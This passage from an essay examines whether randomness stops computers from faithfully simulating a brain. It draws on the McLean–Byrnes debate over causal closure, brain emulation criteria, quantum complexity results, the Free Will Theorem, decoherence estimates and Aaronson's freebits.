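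He also thought evolution was unlikely to have produced a closed level. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many machines can run the same program, but a brain only runs one mind, and keeping the levels separate takes energy. McLean compared natural selection to a hurried programmer who patches new features into old code until everything depends on everything else. Byrnes thought that software and hardware were the wrong terms, because it is hard to say which part of a mechanical calculator is the software, even though the calculator certainly carries out algorithms.

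Part of the disagreement comes from McLean's definition of a simulation. Under this definition, a program simulates a brain at some level if, given that level's description of any state, it outputs the correct description of the later state. Two brains could have identical voltages but a few calcium ions in different places, so that a synapse releases neurotransmitter in one and not in the other. A program that receives only the voltages gets the same input for both brains, so it can't be right about both. The definition therefore requires the program to reproduce the exact sequence of states. Any process that is random at the chosen level can't be simulated in this sense, whether or not the missing details matter to anyone's experience. A definition that required the correct probabilities instead would avoid this problem.

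### Algorithms with random inputs

In the comments on McLean's later post, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, Byrnes's main reply was that algorithms can have inputs. A sorting program needs a list to sort, but it is still an algorithm. In the same way, sights and sounds enter the brain's algorithm from outside, and so does random noise.

His example was Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random through the possible states of a system and averages a quantity over the states it visits. Suppose the true answer is 8.00 and the program uses a million random numbers. With one seed it might print 7.98 ± 0.03, and with another 8.01 ± 0.03. The seed affects every step, so the two runs visit different states, but both answers are correct to within the stated error.

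McLean had suggested that fine details are harmless if a programmer can replace them with their average. Byrnes pointed out that the Monte Carlo program fails this test. If every random number becomes 0.5, the average of the range, the program might print 942. A simulated synapse with a release probability of 0.3 would never release anything if its random number were always 0.5. Such programs need the numbers to be spread out, but they don't need any particular sequence of them.

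Byrnes then imagined running the program outdoors, with a wind gauge supplying the random numbers. Reproducing that exact run would require an extremely detailed simulation of the atmosphere. But the wind is not part of the calculation itself, which a programmer can describe completely in terms of the computer's instructions. Byrnes said the same of thermal noise that slightly alters his train of thought. He added that if he looks up at the night sky, reproducing his thoughts exactly would require simulating the whole Milky Way, and he didn't see why anyone should care.

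McLean's definition of causal closure allows only narrow inputs, because otherwise a programmer could include all of biophysics and call it an input. Noise can meet this requirement even though a simulated brain needs quadrillions of random numbers a second. Since it doesn't matter which random numbers the simulation gets, a pseudo-random generator can produce all of them from a 256-bit seed, which is about as much information as 32 typed characters.

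### When the fluctuations contain a pattern

McLean accepted the Monte Carlo example but said he was worried about lower-level details that are "systematic rather than random". To explain the difference, he imagined that brain temperatures fluctuate between 38°C and 39°C, and described three ways this might affect a simulation.

In the first case, the programmer can set the temperature to 38.5°C everywhere and the simulation still gets the important things right. In the second case, the mind needs the fluctuations as a source of randomness, so the programmer sets the temperature to 38 + x, where x is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. McLean counted both of these cases as causally closed. In the third case, the simulation goes badly wrong even with random fluctuations, because the real ones contain patterns that the mind uses. The program then has to keep calling another function that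 simulates the flow of heat through the brain in detail.

The randomness can be separated from a deterministic core in the first two cases. In the first case there is nothing to separate, and in the second case x is the stream of random numbers. In the third case the separation fails at the level McLean started with, because the random stream must not carry information about the state, but these temperatures do.

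For example, suppose that each patch of tissue is either warm or cool, and stays as it is from one moment to the next with probability 0.9. A neuron fires with probability 0.8 when warm and 0.2 when cool. A programmer who picks "warm" or "cool" by tossing a coin at each moment will get the neuron's average firing rate right, at 0.5. But a real neuron that has just fired is probably warm and will probably stay warm, so it fires again at the next moment with probability 0.644. In the simulation this probability is only 0.5, because each coin toss ignores what the temperature was a moment earlier.

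The programmer can fix this by making the temperature part of the state, as with other noise that has memory. So the third case makes the simulation larger without making it impossible. Whether McLean's practical claim holds depends on how much larger the simulation becomes.

McLean estimated that the most powerful ordinary computer that could exist on Earth would perform about 2^100, or 10^30, operations a second. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, gives rough estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail.

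| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion channels within parts of neurons | 10^22 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals such as ATP | 10^25 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

If these estimates are roughly right, a simulation could track ATP concentrations throughout the brain and still be about 100,000 times below McLean's limit. His argument succeeds only if the mind depends on something close to the paths of individual molecules, and if random numbers can't replace that detail.

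### What evidence would show a hidden pattern?

McLean's examples show that many things influence neurons, but as Rafael Harth, another commenter, objected, this doesn't show that a simulation has to include them. Leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, or change a few spikes without changing what the brain computes. Harth wanted evidence of a mechanism that plays a major computational role and that models of spiking neurons leave out. McLean answered that although each mechanism might be unlikely to matter, there are so many that at least one probably does. If there were 20 mechanisms, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one does would be 88%. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that McLean also has to show that the mechanisms that matter would take a lot of computation to simulate, and a longer list of mechanisms doesn't show that.

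Charlie Steiner objected that even computers can't have perfect causal closure, since his own laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour and that no abstract model would include. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, and pointed to a paper he hadn't yet read but expected to be relevant. That paper, *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), compares predicting a large-scale process from its own past alone with predicting it from the complete past of the small-scale process underneath. If the extra detail never improves the prediction, the large-scale process is self-contained, much as the result of the command c = a + b depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the computer. The predictions are probabilities, so pure chance at the lower level doesn't stop the higher level from being self-contained.

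This test is stricter than the separation requires. Anyone who reads ahead on the random tape of Turing's learning machine can predict choices that can't be predicted from the machine's past behaviour, so the behaviour isn't self-contained in Rosas and colleagues' sense. But replacing the tape with a fresh random one would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The same may be true of neurons. If the positions of a few ions determine whether a vesicle releases its contents, measuring the ions would improve predictions, but a simulation could still use a random number instead.

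Replacing the details is a better test than predicting from them. Researchers could simulate a circuit in great detail, swap its fine fluctuations for random ones with the same probabilities given the voltages, and check whether the circuit still does its job. If it detected a touch on 90% of trials both before and after the swap, the fluctuations were only noise for that purpose. If it dropped to 60%, they contained a pattern that the circuit was using. A change in the exact spikes would not be evidence either way. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a similar comparison between a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simpler ones, to find out how much detail researchers can drop before the results noticeably change.

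Even a systematic pattern in the brain might not matter to the mind. Byrnes imagined that, by accident, his neurons for "banana" slightly excite his neurons for "Red Army", so that about once every five years a thought about bananas makes him think of the Red Army. A simulation without such a link isn't causally closed. But Byrnes said he would obviously still be himself if a surgeon removed the link. Another commenter suggested replacing causal closure with "abstraction adequacy", meaning that the description captures all the relevant features of the brain. Byrnes thought this was better, though it leaves open which features are relevant.

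Until someone does the replacement experiment, the best evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that the mind doesn't depend on delicate patterns. Seth Herd, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, argued that if consciousness required all of McLean's interactions, people would lose it whenever they entered a magnetic field or their body salts became unbalanced. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people who nearly drowned in cold water and whose brain activity stopped for a time, but who recovered as the same people. Any patterns in the fine fluctuations can hardly have survived that, so they are unlikely to store a person's memories or character. Neither argument rules out that they do something useful from moment to moment.

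### The thermostat and the five copies

Byrnes's other examples were about whether a different sequence of thoughts is a loss at all. Suppose his building manager secretly tosses a coin and sets the thermostat to 20°C for heads or 20.1°C for tails. This changes his brain temperature very slightly, so a few vesicles release at different times. The differences grow until he has a good idea in one case but not in the other, or makes a different decision about something he was unsure of. Byrnes thought he would plainly have the same mind and the same consciousness either way, by which he meant more than that he would be conscious in both cases.

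Byrnes said that a practical claim requiring exactly the same thoughts in the same order would therefore be false. But he thought it was so obviously false that McLean hardly needed to argue against it, and said functionalists don't usually hold it. McLean accepted that this was basically the claim he was attacking, though he thought his arguments also counted against weaker versions. He defended the strong version by arguing that if an experience is the running of a program, as functionalists say, the program must specify every detail of the experience. Otherwise the experience has properties that the program lacks.

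This defence leaves out the inputs. A program that simulates someone looking at an apple doesn't specify whether the apple is red or green, and the resulting experience depends on both the program and the apple. Random numbers can complete the description just as the apple does. McLean cited Putnam's probabilistic automaton as an example of functionalism, but in that version a person's next thought already depends partly on chance.

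A commenter raised a different objection, that the thermostat example is persuasive only because Byrnes has the same body throughout. Someone whose mind moves to a computer doesn't keep the same body, so the example is no reason to expect that person to survive the move. That seems right, but Byrnes used the example only to argue that a change in someone's train of thought needn't change the kind of experience they have, not that people could survive as computer programs.

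Byrnes also thought functionalists would say that if five computers ran his brain algorithm with different random seeds, all five would be conscious and have an equal claim to be him. Their thoughts would soon differ, and over months and years their beliefs, memories and goals might diverge too. He added that personal identity is fuzzy anyway, and mentioned Derek Parfit, the philosopher best known for arguing that personal identity matters less than people suppose.

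If the five deterministic computers had the same seed and the same inputs, they would always think the same thoughts. With different seeds, no copy's history is more correct than the others', and the original brain's history is in effect a sixth run. If someone could restore the original brain to the same voltages and connections and let it continue, molecular noise would lead it to a different sequence of thoughts. So if a complete copy had to reproduce the exact sequence, even the restored brain would not qualify.

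Which course the thoughts take can still matter to other people. Suppose a woman dies before deciding whether to sell her house, and her family asks an emulation of her what she would have done. If she was evenly torn, a perfect emulation would say "sell" in about half of its runs. The family would learn only the probability, but if her choice was truly undetermined, there may have been nothing more to learn.

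### Three standards

People who call a simulation complete may mean that it has some experience, the same kind of experience as the original, or the same sequence of experiences. Harth drew a similar distinction between the claims that a digital simulation can be conscious, that a simulation of a brain has a consciousness similar to that brain's, and that a simulation of a person is that person. He thought McLean was arguing about similarity, and advised leaving identity out of the discussion. He thought noise didn't prevent similarity, because a simulation can include noise like the brain's.

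Randomness threatens the first standard least. A simulation with badly wrong noise might be confused or forgetful, as people can be, and still have experiences. Herd expected that even a rough simulation would have experience very like an average human's, though it would not precisely reproduce a particular person's. Anyone arguing that noise makes any experience impossible would have to show that experience depends on the random events themselves.

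Reproducing the same kind of experience requires more, because the simulation must be roughly as likely as the original to be cheerful, remember a song or lose its temper. Noise with the right statistics achieves this, but replacing the noise with fixed averages may not, as the Monte Carlo example shows. The main risk is that the fluctuations contain hidden patterns, since a simulation that missed them would have the wrong probabilities. People can also disagree about how close the match must be. Hatfield-Dodds would have accepted a simulation that differed from him no more than he differs from his usual self when very short of sleep.

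A simulation can reproduce the same sequence of experiences only if someone has recorded the brain's random events, or the tiny details that determined them. McLean's argument is strongest against this standard, but few people who hope for brain emulation need to meet it. JBlack made much the same point in the comments, objecting that McLean had argued against a perfect replica but concluded that no emulation would be conscious at all. McLean replied that his claim was only about the same experience, and edited the post to make this clearer. In the later post, he acknowledged that his arguments do much less to weaken claims about a similar experience, or any experience.

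### How would anyone test an emulation?

Researchers who plan whole brain emulation generally aim for the second standard. None of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria requires an emulation to have the same sequence of thoughts as the original. The criteria begin with a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a simulation that produces basic activity such as slow-wave sleep, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then one whose activity resembles a particular person's more than anyone else's. Three further criteria are that the emulation can fill a person's social role, has mental states of the same kind as the original's, and counts as a continuation of the same person.

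Sandberg and Bostrom accept that noise or chaos may make an emulation behave differently from the original, as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. A strict definition of emulation would require the outputs to match within a fixed tolerance, but this would exclude any chaotic system, and even three neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggest a softer definition that requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation is practically indistinguishable from one possible future of the original.

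They also considered the objection that computers are deterministic and brains may not be. They concluded that a pseudo-random generator or a physical noise source should be enough, unless the brain's noise contains important "hidden variables". McLean had described this 16 years earlier as his third temperature case. They thought it very unlikely that an emulation would need true randomness, but that the difficulty could be profound if hidden variables mattered.

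*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which produces its behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, from a simulation that only matches the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

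Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's internal detail on seven scales, including the accuracy of its connections, its ability to learn and its resolution in time. None of the seven is about randomness. The researchers treat faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match the biological brain, separately and say that the field has no standard way to measure it. They consider it an open empirical question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

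Randomness makes a simulation's faithfulness hard to measure, because comparing it with a recording event by event can give a worse model the better score. Suppose a real synapse releases neurotransmitter after 30% of spikes, at random. A perfect simulation, which also releases after 30% of spikes but at its own random moments, will agree with the recording only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A broken simulation that never releases anything will agree 70% of the time. To avoid this, a tester has to run the simulation many times and compare how often events happen, or score the probabilities that the model assigns to each event. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to go beyond predicting activity and include how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds when experimenters disturb it. Those tests should also compare any mismatch with how much the real animal varies when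 experimenters repeat the same trial.

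## Does quantum randomness resist the separation?

A program can simulate a synapse by drawing a random number for each spike. Quantum theory gives the best reason to think that nature is random at all, but its randomness works differently. In the textbook version, a quantum system changes deterministically until something measures it, and only the result of the measurement is random.

### Amplitudes and measurements

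Suppose a photon can travel along path A or path B. Physicists describe it with two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each path, which can be negative. The Schrödinger equation fixes how they change, so the present amplitudes determine the later ones exactly. If a detector measures which path the photon is on, the probability of finding it on a given path is the squared size of that path's amplitude. Textbook quantum theory doesn't determine which path the photon will be found on.

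A half-silvered mirror gives a photon from path A an amplitude of 1/√2, or about 0.71, on each path, so a detector would find it on either path with probability one half. A photon from path B also gets 0.71 on path A, but −0.71 on path B. If a photon starts on path A and meets two of these mirrors in a row, its final amplitude is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on path A and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on path B, so it always ends up on path A. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference.

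A program that treated the first mirror as a coin toss would put the photon on one path at random. The second mirror would then send it to path B half the time, although a real photon never ends up there. A correct program has to carry both amplitudes through both mirrors and use a random number only at the end.

A classical computer can sample the results of much larger quantum systems in the same way. It calculates the final amplitudes, squares them to get probabilities, and picks a result with a random number U, just as a language model picks a word. The theorem about deterministic cores therefore applies to quantum measurements too, but the core can take an enormous amount of computation.

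### What the simulation costs

Fifty two-state particles have 2^50 possible combinations of states, about 1.1 quadrillion, and each combination has its own amplitude. Storing the amplitudes at 16 bytes each takes about 18 petabytes. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, reported the first simulation of a general-purpose quantum computer with 50 such particles, or qubits. The 16,384 chips they used had only an eighth of the memory they needed, so they compressed each amplitude to two bytes, which generally loses some precision. Every extra qubit doubles the memory required. With 300 qubits there would be about 10^90 amplitudes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

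A program can save memory by adding the contributions to an amplitude one route at a time, as in the sum 0.5 − 0.5, and keeping only the running total. But the number of routes also grows exponentially. As *Quantum gravity computers* explains, a classical computer can simulate a quantum one with modest memory, though in general this takes exponential time.

Many quantum systems take much less computation to simulate. Particles are entangled if describing each one separately leaves out part of their joint state. Fifty unentangled particles need only 100 amplitudes, two each. De Raedt and colleagues mention methods that exploit limited entanglement or other special structure, including one that calculated a small fraction of the amplitudes for circuits of up to 100 qubits. So the number of particles in a brain does not by itself make its quantum physics hard to simulate.

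### No string to fix

Separating the randomness from a classical algorithm leaves a deterministic program that takes a problem x and a string r of random digits. The program runs as fast as before for any fixed r. Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer (2021) emphasised in *The Acrobatics of BQP* that a quantum algorithm has no counterpart to r. Its randomness appears only at the end, when a measurement turns amplitudes into probabilities.

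This is consistent with the theorem about deterministic cores. Fixing U at 0.62 turns a quantum algorithm into a deterministic function of x, but a classical computer may need exponential time to calculate that function because it has to work out the amplitudes before it can use U.

Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 how useful it is to be able to fix the random string. Suppose a randomised program answers yes-or-no questions that are each 20 binary digits long. There are about 1.05 million such questions. A programmer can reduce the chance of error on each one to below one in 2 million by repeating the program and taking the majority answer. A randomly chosen string r then gives about half a wrong answer on average across all the questions. Each string gives a whole number of wrong answers, so an average below one means that at least one string gives none. A programmer who knew that string could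 build it into the program, which would then need no randomness for questions of that length.

Nobody knows whether something similar is possible for every problem in BQP, the class of yes-or-no problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Most proven results on this question use the black-box model, in which an algorithm can give a box inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it.

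In a black-box problem called Forrelation, each of two boxes returns yes or no for any input n digits long. Either both boxes' outputs are random, or the second box's outputs are correlated with the Fourier transform of the first's. A Fourier transform breaks a function down into wave-like patterns. A quantum computer can distinguish the two cases with better than chance accuracy after a single query. A classical computer needs roughly 2^(n/2)/n queries, or about 10 trillion when n is 100.

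In its main theorem, *The Acrobatics of BQP* considers a long list of Forrelation puzzles and asks whether the boxes are related in at least one of them. If a helper points to the right puzzle, a quantum computer can quickly check it. The paper proves that without the helper, a quantum computer cannot solve the problem efficiently, even if it can consult a classical machine that solves NP problems and a whole hierarchy of harder ones. This could not happen if the checking used ordinary randomness, because a computer could draw the string r first and give it to the NP machine, which could then search for the right puzzle itself.

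Theorems about black boxes rule out only methods that would work for every box. A classical program might still do better by exploiting the details of a particular quantum system, and nobody has proved outright that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that classical computers cannot.

There is also indirect evidence that classical computers cannot quickly sample the results of some quantum experiments, whose probabilities are extremely difficult to estimate. If a fast classical program could sample those results, a machine in the hierarchy above NP could estimate the probability of each one from the share of random strings r that lead to it. Most computer scientists think such a machine could not do this, so the fast program probably does not exist.

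### Results from 2026

Adleman's trick works for classical randomised algorithms with any black box, but *Promises should be taken seriously* (2026) gives a black box for which the trick has no quantum version. With access to this box, quantum computers have no advantage on problems where every input is allowed. But they can solve some problems that allow only certain inputs and that no fast classical program can solve, even with a helpful string built in for each input length.

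Two other results widened the gap between quantum and classical computers in the black-box model. Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, proved that a classical computer cannot efficiently verify the answer to Forrelation, even by questioning an all-powerful but untrusted adviser. Goldin, Lombardi and Morimae (2026), in *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*, built a black box that makes every NP problem easy for classical computers but leaves some other problems easy only for quantum computers. A quantum computer can also prove to a classical one that it has this advantage.

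In November 2026 an AI-generated proof established a limit on quantum advantage. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, considered a quantum algorithm that asks a black box T questions and then answers yes or no. A deterministic classical algorithm can estimate the probability of "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, with at most

(4T)^8 × ε^(−14) × δ^(−8)

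questions. It repeatedly asks about whichever input digit has a large influence on the answer. After that, one random number is enough to choose "yes" or "no" with nearly the right probability, so on most inputs the separation works without exponentially many questions.

The guarantee is still very weak in practice. For one quantum question, with ε and δ both 0.1, the formula allows about 7 × 10^26 classical questions, and it leaves out the time needed to decide what to ask. Forrelation is not a counterexample, because related boxes make up a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem covers decision problems. It does not guarantee an efficient way to sample long strings of quantum results.

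### Deutsch's principle

A quantum computer also works with amplitudes, so it does not need to store them all as separate numbers. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He argued that quantum theory is compatible with this principle if the computer is quantum.

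Deutsch defined a computer as perfectly simulating a system if no experiment on their inputs and outputs could distinguish the two statistically. His principle therefore requires the computer to give each result with the same probability as the system, but not to reproduce the particular results of one run. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even a coin toss, because it is deterministic. A quantum computer can generate random results by preparing a particle with equal amplitudes for two states and measuring it. Deutsch pointed out that a quantum computer still cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

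Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain this way would require the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy, which nobody could measure. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* raises the more technical doubt that quantum computers, which handle only finitely many basic states at a time, may not be able to simulate every natural process.

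These are good reasons not to treat the principle as established. But measuring 10^26 particles would be just as difficult if they obeyed Newton's laws, so the difficulty has nothing to do with randomness. It also matters only if a simulation has to include every particle, and most plans for brain emulation would leave out nearly all of that detail.

### Random numbers drawn in advance

John Conway, who imagined gremlins supplying the random inputs to a deterministic machine, later applied a similar idea to quantum physics. He and Simon Kochen proved what they called the Free Will Theorem, which concerns particles with a measurable property called "squared spin". Measuring it along any direction gives 0 or 1, and measuring it along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and a 0.

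In 1967 Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that a particle cannot have a fixed measurement result for every direction. A later version of their proof needs only 33 directions. Any way of labeling each of them 0 or 1 breaks the rule for perpendicular directions.

Physicists can also prepare twin particles that give the same answer when measured along the same direction. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008) describes a thought experiment with two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob. Alice measures one particle along one of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, and Bob measures the other along one of the 33 directions. The measurements are so close in time that even light could not carry information about one choice to the other particle before it is measured.

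Suppose earlier events and Alice's choice determined her results, and earlier events and Bob's choice determined his. Because the twins agree, the answers fixed for Bob's particle would have to be right for whichever three directions Alice chose. Those answers would then label all 33 directions without breaking the rule, which is impossible. So if the experimenters' choices are free, the past does not determine the particles' responses. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests calling this the "freshly-generated randomness theorem", since dice could make the choices just as well as people.

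Conway and Kochen thought that their theorem also ruled out theories in which nature uses random numbers. They wrote that "it will plainly make no difference" to let the numbers "be given in advance", which would make the theory deterministic, so the theorem would apply. The physicist Roderich Tumulka objected that the right probabilities depend on what both experimenters choose. Conway and Kochen replied that a separate random list could be prepared for each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices, and the right one used later.

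But selecting the right list for Alice's particle would require information about Bob's distant choice. *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues, 2009), a reply that Tumulka co-wrote, therefore argues that drawing the numbers in advance makes a big difference. In a random theory, the probabilities of Alice's results can be independent of Bob's choice, but once the random numbers are fixed in advance, her actual results must depend on his choice in at least some cases.

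Goldstein and colleagues seem to be right about the physics, but the problem does not affect a simulation. A single function f can take Alice's choice, Bob's choice and a random number U, and return both results with the right probabilities. Nobody can split f into one function that uses only Alice's choice and U, and another that uses only Bob's choice and U. A computer that simulates both particles does not need to split f, because it has both choices in memory. Two computers that each simulate one particle would fail only if they were far apart and could not communicate during the experiment.

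### Are quantum random sequences uncomputable?

An endless sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable. In *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*, Calude and Svozil make the stronger claim that an ideal quantum device that runs forever could never produce a computable sequence, not even one of all 0s.

Their argument uses the Kochen-Specker result. If a program could compute the sequence, they say, each measurement would have had a definite result before anyone made it. But for systems with more than two basic states, assigning definite values to all possible measurements leads to a contradiction, so no such program exists. The argument assumes that a measurement's result would not depend on which other measurements accompany it. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) adds that unpredictability alone would not be enough to rule out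 such a program, since some unpredictable experiments could produce computable sequences if they ran forever.

The weak point is the step from a computable sequence to definite values. A program that happened to match the device would give values only for the measurements actually made. The contradiction requires values for all 33 directions at once, including those nobody measured. So the argument must also assume that a computable record shows the results were fixed in advance.

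Even if Calude and Svozil are right, they have shown only that no program can reproduce an infinite sequence of their device's outputs. The probabilities of those outputs are still computable, and brains produce only finite sequences, to which the result does not apply.

### Is quantum theory really random?

Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement, and on some accounts nothing random happens. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, the amplitudes always follow the Schrödinger equation. The detector that measures the photon after one mirror ends up in two states, one for each path, and so does anyone who reads it. Each version of the reader sees a single result. A complete simulation would keep all the amplitudes and use no random numbers.

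In David Bohm's theory, a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides it along a deterministic path. Results look random because nobody knows exactly where the particle started. Calude, Campbell and colleagues note in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (2014) that almost every possible starting position has a random, uncomputable sequence of digits. Bohm's theory therefore resembles a deterministic core that receives a random input at the start. The Kochen-Specker result and others like it require this core to let distant particles influence one another.

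Other physicists think that measurements involve a real, random collapse of the amplitudes, and some of them link this collapse to consciousness. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, points out that these theories are new physics, because a sealed box containing a collapse would not obey the Schrödinger equation. An experiment could in principle detect the difference, but so far none has.

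Step 1 of the argument from randomness, as a claim about complete physical descriptions, therefore depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that is unsettled. If many-worlds or Bohm's theory is correct, the complete physical state determines what comes next. But both theories give measurement results the usual quantum probabilities, at least in ordinary conditions, so a program that samples from those probabilities does not depend on whether either theory is correct.

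### Does the brain keep its amplitudes?

Interference disappears easily. Suppose a stray molecule between the two mirrors moves one way if the photon is on path A and another way if it is on path B. The two contributions to path B now correspond to different states of the molecule, so they no longer cancel, and the photon ends up there half the time. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence. After decoherence, a program can treat the first mirror as a coin toss, keep one path and discard the other, which makes the simulation take much less computation.

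In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly stray molecules in the warm, wet brain would destroy quantum effects. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. Tegmark calculated that collisions and electrical forces would end this state in about 10^−20 seconds. He also considered microtubules, protein tubes inside cells where Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that quantum computation takes place, and estimated that quantum effects there would last 10^−13 seconds. Neural activity takes a millisecond or more, at least 10 billion times longer than the microtubule estimate.

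Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In the Penrose-Hameroff proposal, the alternative states of a microtubule are much closer together than Tegmark assumed, so their effects on the surroundings differ less. After this and other corrections, they calculated that the quantum states would last 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts longer-lasting quantum states at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists expect. They suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might protect the states for long enough to affect neurons.

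Their corrected figure is still at least ten times too short without that extra protection, for which they had no direct evidence. Tegmark's estimate for firing neurons does not depend on the dispute about microtubules. Even if that estimate were off by a large factor, no neuron could stay in a mixture of firing and not firing long enough to take part in a quantum computation.

In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested a better-protected candidate, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which interact only weakly with their surroundings. He proposed that certain calcium phosphate molecules could keep these nuclei entangled for many hours. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes and argued that the real figure was probably much lower. Even a few seconds would be long compared with the time a neuron takes to fire. But to compute with these nuclei, the brain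 would also have to entangle them in an organised way and let the results influence which neurons fire, and nobody has shown that it does either.

### Noise with a quantum origin

Decoherence doesn't mean that the brain's noise is classical. In 2014 the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued that all the randomness people successfully describe with probabilities, including the toss of a coin, comes from quantum uncertainty. They calculated that the tiny quantum uncertainty in a billiard ball's path grows so much over about eight collisions that nobody can predict what the ball will hit next. For water molecules, it takes less than one collision.

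Albrecht and Phillips attribute the randomness of a coin toss to randomness in the thrower's neurons. Random molecular motion in the nervous system makes a person's timing uncertain by about a millisecond. They estimated that this is enough to change how many times the coin turns over before someone catches it, so that heads and tails become about equally likely.

These are rough estimates from simple models, but they bear on whether the molecular events behind a vesicle's release are truly undetermined, which recordings from neurons cannot show. If quantum uncertainty dominates after a single collision, the molecules may have no exact earlier positions and speeds to determine the release, unless something like Bohm's theory is true. Step 1 would then have better support than from the biology alone.

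The quantum origin of this noise does not support step 2, because a program can sample it as easily as any other noise. The surrounding molecules destroy interference between "released" and "not released" almost immediately, so the program can draw one random number and record the result. A thousand synapses therefore need a thousand random numbers, not 2^1,000 amplitudes. Quantum theory also governs how quickly an ion channel opens, but that rate can be measured instead of calculated from the channel's atoms.

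Simulating a brain would be much harder if it performed quantum computations. If interference among a few hundred entangled particles affected a person's decisions, simulating them could be beyond any classical computer. Drawing random numbers during the simulation would give the wrong probabilities, as it does for the photon. Euan McLean's practical claim about computer simulations, which covers only non-quantum computers, could then be false. A large enough quantum computer might still be able to run the simulation, using its own measurements as the source of randomness.

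## What if part of the brain follows no computable law?

The separation needs a law that gives the probability of each next state. Suppose all anyone could ever say about a synapse's release probability p is that it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If the random number U is 0.1, the simulated synapse releases, and if U is 0.9, it doesn't. If U is 0.4, the program can't determine whether the synapse releases. A programmer could pick p = 0.4, but nobody could say whether the simulation had the right probabilities.

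Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores the possibility that physics supplies no probabilities for some events in the brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that brains have no stable probabilities that anyone could discover. Roger Penrose thinks the brain follows a definite law that no computer can calculate.

### Freebits

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Aaronson asks whether some of the uncertainty about what a person will do could be Knightian because physics itself provides no odds.

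A particle's amplitudes give exact probabilities for every measurement, so ordinary quantum randomness doesn't count as Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be assigned exact probabilities. A robot that consulted a radioactive atom before each decision would be unpredictable only in the way roulette is. Any Knightian uncertainty must therefore be about the amplitudes themselves. Aaronson defines a freebit as a qubit whose most complete physical description still involves Knightian uncertainty.

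Most particles are not freebits, because physicists could work out their states from how they were produced. The temperature of a lamp's filament, for example, fixes the probabilities for the light it gives off. For a particle to be a freebit, no event large enough to leave a record can have fixed its state since the universe began. The known laws of physics describe how states change, but they don't settle every detail of the universe's initial state. Aaronson says that Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Turing had independently suggested looking for freedom in that initial state instead of in the laws.

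A freebit could affect a person's decision if a photon left over from the early universe arrived undisturbed and entered the nervous system. The photon's state would determine whether an ion channel opens, the channel would make a neuron fire slightly earlier, and the network would amplify the difference until the person says yes instead of no. By then the photon's state would have left a large-scale record, so it would no longer be a freebit, and later decisions would need new ones. Unlike Eddington's will, freebits don't change the odds that quantum theory gives. Aaronson suggests that the decision could even be said to explain the photon's ancient state, because nothing recorded that state earlier.

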